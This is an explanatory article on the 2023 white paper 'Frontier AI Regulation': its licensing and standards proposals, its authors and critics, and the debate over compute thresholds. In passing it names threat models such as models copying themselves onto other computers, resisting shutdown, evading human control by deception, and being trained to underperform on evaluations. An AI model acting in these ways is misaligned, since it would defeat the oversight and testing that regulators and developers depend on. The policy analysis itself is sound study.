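# The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" and its reception

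## What was the paper, and what debate did it enter?

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* is a white paper on how governments might regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm. They published it on 6 July 2023 and last revised it that November. The paper had no legal force and did not bind the companies whose staff worked on it, although OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hosted a copy on its website.

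"Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed three "building blocks" for regulating what it called frontier AI models, roughly, general-purpose models capable enough that they might pose severe risks to public safety. First, governments would bring experts together to write safety standards and keep them current. Second, developers would register and report on their work, so that regulators would know what was being developed. Third, some mechanism would make developers follow the standards. The options ranged from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority with the power to fine, to a licence that a developer would need before releasing a model widely or even before training it. The paper also proposed an initial set of standards, under which a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts test it, decide whether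 and how to release it based on the results, and continue monitoring it afterwards. It described self-regulation by the industry as an important first step, but not enough on its own.

### The vocabulary

A foundation model learns from a huge and varied body of data, often billions of pages of public text, and people can then adapt it to many tasks, such as summarising a speech, moderating a chat or writing code. In 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Engineers used to build a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, and train it on examples that people had labelled, as Microsoft recounted in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). Foundation models are awkward to regulate because they have so many uses. A law against discrimination in mortgage lending applies to a bank that uses GPT-4 to judge applicants, but the company that trained the model cannot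 list everything its customers will do with it.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, abbreviated as FLOP. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), and each chip sustains 10^14 operations a second, the run uses a little under 10^25 FLOP. The speed and duration are illustrative, but the number of chips is realistic, since the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. Regulators are interested in compute because developers plan the figure in advance and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Microsoft nonetheless called it an imperfect proxy for capability, and one that better algorithms would probably weaken.

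A trained model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, though "Frontier AI Regulation" used "open-source", the more common term at the time. Developers cannot take back an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, which is why openness became one of the most contentious issues in the debate over the paper.

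A duty to register requires a developer to tell an authority what it is making, but not to wait for approval, much as American companies with listed shares file accounts with the securities regulator and carry on trading. A licensing rule requires approval first, as when a drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, describes a licence as an act of exclusion, since the law bars everyone without one from the activity, and adds that it also imposes duties on the holder. The authority can usually revoke a licence too, and the threat of losing it pushes the holder to meet those duties.

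### Spring 2023

The paper came out four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures. No such pause followed, but the letter also called for regulation: new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Much of this reappears in the paper, though the letter's list does not include licensing.

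Licensing was discussed most publicly on 16 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness to propose two or three rules. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposes a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposes safety standards that would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

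The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency with the power to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she opposed a new agency but conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Graham favoured an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and the law firm Pillsbury also counted Senators Durbin, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman replied that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed people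 across a wide range of cognitive tasks), not for what models could do that day. In its report on the hearing, Fortune (2023) said there was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, endorsed Altman's call. Fortune (2023) reported on 25 May that its president, Brad Smith, thought existing law would be enough for most applications of AI but that foundation models needed new law and a new agency. Microsoft's blueprint was more detailed than Altman's proposal. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model, and to get one it would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, submit the model to internal and outside testers before release, and monitor it afterwards. Data centre operators would also need licences, with duties based on the rules that require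 banks to know who their customers are. Microsoft would use a compute threshold to decide which models counted, and replace it with a capability test as soon as someone could devise a good one. The blueprint also mentioned, without naming them, "important forthcoming contributions" from OpenAI on these topics. "Frontier AI Regulation", which appeared six weeks later with authors from both companies, is an obvious candidate.

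Europe was closer to passing a law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and on 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The law firm K&L Gates (2023) noted that members had added provisions on foundation models to the Commission's text. According to Cooley's summary, these would require a provider to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to register its model in an EU database before putting it on the market. The summary doesn't mention any requirement for an official to approve a model before release.

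Licensing was already part of the public debate when "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared. A footnote in the paper cites the 16 May hearing, a call for a licensing regime by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and American opinion polls, one of which found 52 percent support in January 2022 for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The paper's proposals closely resemble Altman's three points, but it is hard to tell which influenced the other, because a text with 24 authors and a workshop behind it was probably in draft by the time he testified.

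### Two forerunners from May 2023

Many of the technical ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation* come from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Seven of the 21 people who wrote that study also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The study called for developers to run two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The study listed nine areas to test, including cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to spread to other computers. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. The study defined "extreme" harm as on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on a comparable scale. Its cautious rule of thumb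 was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

Shevlane and colleagues also set out when the tests should happen. Before a large training run, the developer studies smaller models to try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. During the run it tests at regular intervals, and alarming results are a reason to pause. It then releases the model gradually, while outside researchers and auditors examine it, and keeps testing once the public has access. The safety standards in "Frontier AI Regulation" follow this scheme closely, though assessments of "controllability" largely take the place of the alignment tests. Shevlane and colleagues also touched on something like a development licence when they wrote that, in a mature system, an auditor or regulator might have to approve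 a risky training run. They did not develop the idea, but Anderljung and colleagues took it up and asked what powers a regulator would need. The weakness of both works is that the tests hardly existed. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that very few evaluations covered harm on this scale, and Anderljung and colleagues described the methods as being at an early stage.

The other forerunner was an opinion survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). They described AI rules as developing in stages, in which companies experiment, good practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislatures turn the standards into law. They hoped to help good practices emerge. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023 they sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents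 supported a given practice, and 98% supported risk assessment before release, dangerous capability evaluations, outside audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Schuett co-wrote, cited these percentages in support of several of its standards.

I would be wrong to read the survey as a vote for regulation, one might say, and its own design explains why.

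The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and availability, and those from AI companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36). Every statement concerned what companies should do, not what the law should require. Notifying a government before deployment, the practice most similar to registration, was among the five least supported practices, with a score of 0.9. Avoiding large jumps in capability, which "Frontier AI Regulation" recommends for future frontier models, drew the most disagreement, though only 16.2% of respondents disagreed.

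### What the authors left out

Anderljung and colleagues said that much of their discussion of regulators applied most directly to the United States, and hoped that other countries could adapt it. They took no position on which agency should regulate frontier AI. They dealt only with severe risks to public safety, and acknowledged that many other harms from AI would need other rules. They also supported measures to make society more resilient, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but these were outside the paper's scope.

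Anderljung and colleagues called their standards initial, and they disagreed among themselves about how to define the models that the rules would cover. They were more guarded than Microsoft about licensing. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. But they did not want governments to wait for certainty, and they thought it important to begin taking practical steps "today", starting with standards and better information for regulators.

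## Who wrote it, and what did signing it mean?

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company as their affiliation on the title page: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere. Another author, Yonadav Shavit, listed Harvard but worked on the paper as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

| Affiliation | Authors |
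|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield (also University of Toronto, Schwartz Reisman Institute and Vector Institute) |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI | Sara Hooker |
| Harvard, while contracting for OpenAI | Yonadav Shavit |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Markus Anderljung (also Center for a New American Security), Anton Korinek (also Brookings and University of Virginia), Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager (also University of California, Los Angeles) |
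| Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, a law firm | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |
| Other universities | Shahar Avin (Cambridge), Justin Bullock (Washington; also Convergence Analysis), Tantum Collins (Harvard), Noam Kolt (Toronto) |
| Other think tanks and non-profits | Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Duncan Cass-Beggs (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Ben Chang (Andrew W. Marshall Foundation), Tim Fist (Center for a New American Security), Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project) |

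The company count depends slightly on whether it includes Hadfield, a Toronto professor who listed OpenAI last of her four affiliations. No author listed an affiliation with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, or Meta, the large company most committed to publishing its model weights. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, did give feedback, and the acknowledgements thank him and 34 others. Every institution in the table is American, British or Canadian. None is a civil rights group, a consumer body or an open-source software organisation, and some of the loudest objections to the paper came from open-source advocates.

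The authors did not all do the same amount of work. Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe receive the fullest credit, for writing, research, convening the group and setting the paper's direction. Barnhart, Korinek and Whittlestone are credited with editing, convening, detailed input and direction. The remaining eighteen share one general description, which ranges from writing and research to giving detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft. Someone in that group could have spent weeks drafting or an afternoon discussing the paper. The six leading contributors are listed first, in alphabetical order, so Anderljung's name heads the citation.

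The contribution credits make the paper look more like a company product than the list of authors does. Company staff were a third of the authors but half of the six leading contributors, and two of the three people with the fullest credit worked at OpenAI. But the two corresponding authors, Anderljung and Korinek, both belonged to GovAI and listed no company affiliation.

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied large-scale risks. According to GovAI, it succeeded two smaller groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and another at Oxford in 2017, and left the university to become an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI and OpenAI, the two organisations that did most of the writing, already had close ties through Jade Leung. Her GovAI biography says she helped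 to found and lead the centre as head of research and partnerships before she became OpenAI's governance lead.

### What a signature committed them to

Signing the paper formally committed people to very little. A note below the author list explains that the people named did not necessarily agree with every claim, and that their employers did not necessarily agree either. Horvitz's name therefore doesn't show that Microsoft accepted the paper's cautious position on licensing, and Microsoft's own blueprint had gone further. A signature also doesn't show that the signatory favoured a licence for training a model, since the note does not identify who objected to what. Hooker later criticised compute thresholds, which the paper had suggested as a first way to identify frontier models.

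Around the time of publication, Anderljung gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said he would mostly summarise the paper but would also say things that other authors would disagree with. He called the paper a "big project" with 26 authors, though the title page lists 24.

OpenAI listed "Frontier AI Regulation" on its own website under the heading "Publication". It included the disclaimer, so the listing does not mean the company endorsed each proposal. But companies choose what to put on their research pages, and Altman had already asked the Senate for similar rules. OpenAI seems to have been happy to be associated with the case for regulation but unwilling to be held to the details.

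### Why they wrote as a coalition

Soon after the paper appeared, Anderljung and Bullock both replied online to a reader who found its proposals unambitious. Anderljung wrote that he saw the paper's main value in assembling a fairly broad coalition, from many organisations, to make the case for regulating frontier models. He accepted that papers with many authors are difficult to write, especially on a contentious subject, and that their recommendations often come out weaker than they otherwise would, but he thought the coalition was worth these drawbacks. He also worried that loud calls for regulation from industry, especially for burdensome regulation, could backfire because people might assume that the companies had ulterior motives.

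Bullock, who stressed that he was not speaking for the whole group, described the same compromise. He said the authors came from universities, laboratories, industry and non-profits, and had not found it easy to agree. They had looked for useful next steps they could all support, rather than trying to devise ambitious new tools. He granted that the criticism of the paper's ambition was fair, but he thought it significant that these particular people had agreed on anything at all, and he counted that as progress.

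Anderljung, who helped write the paper, favoured stronger regulation than it proposed. He told the same reader that developers would need something like a licence, or approval in advance, before deploying such models, and ideally before training particularly risky ones. Cloud companies might have to check that anyone buying more than a certain amount of computing power held the right licence. He said he wanted "more intense versions" of the paper's proposals but had many doubts, including about the difficulty of writing regulation when the practices it would require were still so immature.

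But compromise is too simple an explanation for all of the paper's caution. On 7 July, one day after publication, four GovAI researchers, including the paper's co-authors Schuett and Anderljung, sent a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) asked the government to require reports of training runs above a threshold, to make sellers of very large amounts of computing power verify their customers' identities, and to impose extra review on companies that wanted more computing power. A small group can agree more easily on firm, specific requests like these. Yet the four were about as hesitant about licensing as the 24 had been. They called it promising and said that policymakers should seriously consider it, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would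 warrant it.

### Howard's charge

Despite the coalition, the suspicion of motives that Anderljung feared came within four days. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) wrote that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, and to organisations funded by investors in those companies.

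The title page supports the first half. Six authors listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Shavit makes seven. Two more had worked for DeepMind earlier. Collins spent five years there, according to Penguin Random House's biography page, *Tantum Collins*, and Schuett had been an intern on its policy team. That makes nine of the 24, without counting Horvitz, whose employer was OpenAI's largest investor, so "many" is reasonable. Howard had less support for calling OpenAI a co-creator of the paper, since the disclaimer separates employees from employers, but OpenAI had contributed to the confusion by listing the paper as a publication.

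The second half is harder to test, because Howard named neither the investors nor the organisations. Some figures are available for GovAI, one of several non-profits on the title page. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists its funding up to July 2022 as nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of that money. In an undated statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI said that most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy and that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations. That policy ruled out direct donations from OpenAI or Google while it applied. But wealthy people behind the philanthropic funds could still have held stakes in AI companies, which is closer to what Howard alleged.

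GovAI's personal ties to the companies are easier to document than any financial ones. The same statement lists Dafoe as chair of GovAI's advisory board while he was DeepMind's head of long-term AI strategy and governance. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles called for care and asked staff and affiliates with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to withdraw from the decisions concerned. Former GovAI researchers had taken jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties mean that "company" and "independent" authors were less distinct than the affiliations suggest, though they don't make the paper's arguments wrong. Howard's related warning, that licensing would give large companies a route to regulatory capture, does not depend on anyone's motives, and academics later developed it further.

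Howard also thought that OpenAI had turned away from wide consultation. He compared the paper unfavourably with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with Brundage as lead author. That report urged researchers to bring more kinds of people into the discussion, and Howard noted that it had 26 authors from 14 institutions. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors and 22 numbered affiliations on its title page, a few of them parts of the same university, so by numbers alone it was at least as broad. His objection makes more sense if it was about which people the authors had brought in.

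Howard was among the people consulted on the paper, and his essay began as a red-team review of it. Leung and Anderljung agreed to the process and gave him drafts before release, and Shavit, a co-author, helped him strengthen his critique. "Frontier AI Regulation" thanks Howard in its acknowledgements, so the people named there were not all supporters of the paper.

### Where the authors went next

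Leung rose highest in government. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), so she left in the year the paper came out. She became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. On 15 August 2025 the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) that she would also advise the prime minister. She would report to him and to the technology secretary, and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute.

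She held both posts for a little over a year. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 23 September, announced that she would step back from them at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office credited her with a leading role in setting up the AI Security Institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also praised her work on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on AI Growth Zones in Britain.

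Anderljung stayed at GovAI but helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. He is listed as a vice-chair in the first draft, which the European Commission circulated in November 2024, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) places him in Working Group 4. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text as independent experts, working with comments from about 1,000 stakeholders, so Anderljung was not an EU official. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired his group. Howard had thanked her for reviewing his essay, which quoted her view that "We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation".

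Collins had already left a White House job, as an assistant director at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, when the paper appeared. GovAI's biography, *Tantum Collins*, lists him at Harvard for the academic year 2023–24. It does not mention the National Security Council, where he handled AI as director for technology and national security during the Biden administration, so he very probably returned to government for that post after the paper came out. According to Penguin Random House, he now runs an AI research start-up.

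These careers are weak evidence that the paper influenced governments, because several of its authors had already advised them. Collins had already held one White House job. Anderljung had spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI, and Schuett had advised the British government on AI regulation before he joined GovAI.

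## What counts as a frontier model, and how could a law identify one?

"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors did not fully agree on which models should count. They warned that the definition was too imprecise for a binding rule, and in an appendix they discussed several ways to sharpen it without recommending one.

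The definition covers only foundation models. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules possible. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. Such a system is dangerous, but the definition excludes it because it does only one thing. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that anyone who builds a toxin designer either intends the harm or can foresee it, so the law can hold that person liable without a new regime for frontier AI. They thought it was urgent to amend existing law where it did not cover such tools. The definition does include a general model that someone could fine-tune (train further on specialised data) into a toxin designer, because its developer may not know that the model can do this.

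The definition includes the word "could" because many of the proposed safety standards apply before anyone knows what a model can do. If the rules covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities, a developer would have no duty to run the tests that might prove them. In 2023, "Frontier AI Regulation" took the view that no deployed model had such capabilities, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The word "could" makes the definition broad, and the paper accepted that any workable definition would cover some harmless models.

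"Frontier AI Regulation" counts only severe harm, meaning significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. Its examples were a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattack, and one that evades human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not know exactly where to draw the line. They suggested that an expert regulator could keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, though the list might grow until it overburdened developers. A legislature could restrain the regulator by telling it to consider how much harm a model would add to what would happen anyway, and how likely that added harm is. They expected those estimates to be very difficult and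 contentious.

### Danger or novelty

Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development without reference to danger, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator might identify such work by checking whether a model uses more training compute than any system already deployed. The regulator could then apply the rules without first judging how dangerous the model was, but the rules would also cover a model that used a record amount of compute and posed no severe risk.

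In their May 2023 study of model evaluation, Shevlane and colleagues had already defined frontier models relative to other models. A frontier model's capabilities had to be close to, or above, the average of the most capable existing models, and it had to differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. The second condition matters because an unfamiliar kind of model has no track record.

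These definitions diverge as models age. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent. Two years later, a dozen better models exist, but it can still help the amateur. A definition based on novelty would no longer cover it, but the paper's main definition would, unless society's defences had improved enough to remove the severe risk, a possibility the appendix allows for. The word "frontier" fits the novelty definition better, but the case for regulation depends on how dangerous a model is.

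### Knowing before training begins

If a law covers the development of models as well as their release, a company must be able to determine before training starts whether the law applies. The appendix treats this as a basic requirement. It points towards defining models by inputs such as data, algorithms and compute, because there are no test results before training. But in 2023 nobody had a rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous.

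The simplest option in the appendix is a compute threshold, which would treat any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. At the illustrative chip speed used earlier, that is 100,000 chips running for a little under four months. A developer would know in advance whether its model would exceed the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues also liked that the rule was objective, and thought that a company able to pay for that much compute could probably pay for compliance. They estimated that the computing alone would cost close to $100 million or more in 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an advanced chip, which they called rather optimistic.

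Anderljung and colleagues gave less reasoning for the number itself. They chose 10^26 operations because it was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model by 2023, and they had no evidence that danger begins there. The threshold made sense as long as the models to worry about were the next ones, trained with more computation than any existing model.

The appendix also uses 10^26 FLOP as the limit of an exemption. Models below it would be clearly outside the rules, so university groups and small companies would not need legal advice to know whether the rules applied to them. This is the more modest use of the number because it leaves open whether models above the limit are regulated. A regulator could still exempt those that had no reasonable chance of being dangerous.

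Another option is to compare each new model with the most capable ones that tests have shown to be safe. A planned model would be exempt if it is expected to perform worse than a known safe one. The regulated group would then shrink as evidence accumulated, which would not happen with a fixed numerical threshold. But a developer might use less compute and data than the safe model required and still surpass it with a better algorithm. To notice that, a regulator would need to understand the algorithm, which the developer would very likely want to keep secret.

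Open-weight models create a loophole in any compute threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Someone else downloads them and trains the model for another 3 × 10^25. The model has now had 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training, although neither party exceeded the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would close much of the loophole, but it would also impose duties on developers using as little as 10^24 FLOP, whom the proposed exemption was meant to spare.

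### A threshold that falls

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold over time. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests in its appendix lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

How quickly a compute threshold would have to fall depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP, at three assumed rates of improvement.

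| Years later | Need halves each year | Need falls threefold each year | Need falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a law that kept a 10^26 threshold for three years would then miss models that matched the capability of its original targets with one twenty-seventh of the compute. The rates are assumptions, and a legislature would struggle to find an agreed figure to replace them. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that had measured algorithmic efficiency in AI, and no agreement on which performance test to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it.

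Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 2.7-fold in three years. Combined with the threefold assumption, that makes a given capability roughly 73 times cheaper after three years, so what cost $100 million would cost about $1.4 million. A threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would then reach start-ups and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because an equally dangerous model now takes less compute, and also a reason to raise it, because a lower threshold burdens more developers, including poorer ones. A deeper problem, which Anderljung and colleagues had seen, is that their scheme partly relied on advanced models remaining expensive. They wrote that if millions of people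 could make one, governments might have to concentrate on how people use models and on defending against misuse.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's estimate, so a fixed threshold also catches more models at the top. In 2023, 10^26 FLOP was more than any existing model had used. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

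### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", later made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds that governments had adopted shortsighted and likely to fail. By then the White House had set a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order and the EU had settled on 10^25, but neither had explained why it chose that number.

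Hooker's main evidence was that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Better data, instruction training and other techniques accounted for much of the improvement. This is strong evidence that size is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence about compute, because a small model trained on a great deal of data can use a lot of compute. Hooker, who worked for Cohere's research arm, also included Cohere's Command R among the small models that outperform larger ones.

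The practical objections to a compute threshold are harder to dismiss. It treats two models alike if they used the same amount of training compute, even if only one has had safety training. Some models consist of several specialised parts and use only a few of them for any given question, and the rules did not specify whether to count the compute used to train all the parts. A model that serves many languages needs more compute than a model of similar ability in one language, so a single threshold penalises it. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

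Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, using an index of several measures rather than compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on the essay, also recommended dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models in proportion to the number released, but it would always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous. An index of performance also fails the test that the appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation" started from, that a law can identify a model before it exists, because performance can't be measured until then.

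### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker within weeks. Both worked at GovAI, and Heim had given feedback on the 2023 paper. They conceded most of Hooker's points about compute as a measure of danger. Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. These correlations are imperfect, so compute is, in their words, "a very crude proxy for risk". But they argued that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for.

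"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that regulators should use a compute threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and perhaps take a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft. The test results would determine what further safeguards the model needed. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop the precautions. The paper compares this with American environmental regulation, in which a contaminant above a certain concentration triggers a full risk assessment rather than an automatic clean-up.

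A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and few measures meet both requirements as well as training compute. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Capability tests come closer to measuring what matters, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and a company can choose favorable tests or deliberately train the model to do badly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models.

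The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker wanted other measures alongside compute, and Heim and Koessler wanted capability tests after it. Six months before Hooker's essay, Anderljung and Korinek had called compute "just a proxy" for capability, which was itself only a proxy for risk. The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because testing can exempt them. But it does not address dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to test those.

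### What reasoning models did to the line

OpenAI released a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. It was a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) described the consequences for compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The model improved on other leading models in mathematics and coding without the far larger training run that many people had expected to produce OpenAI's next advance. It did even better when given more time to think, but that extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it adds nothing to the training total. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

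Reasoning models also made total training compute harder to calculate. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked whether the compute used to generate artificial training data counts, and whether a failed run counts twice if it restarts from an earlier point. If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model regulated as well? A law could answer each of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around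 the rules.

By 2026 there were several well-known ways to make a model more capable while staying under a training-compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes extra computation at the time of use, fine-tuning that typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation is the hardest for a threshold to address, because the small model can have much of the large one's ability with a fraction of its training compute.

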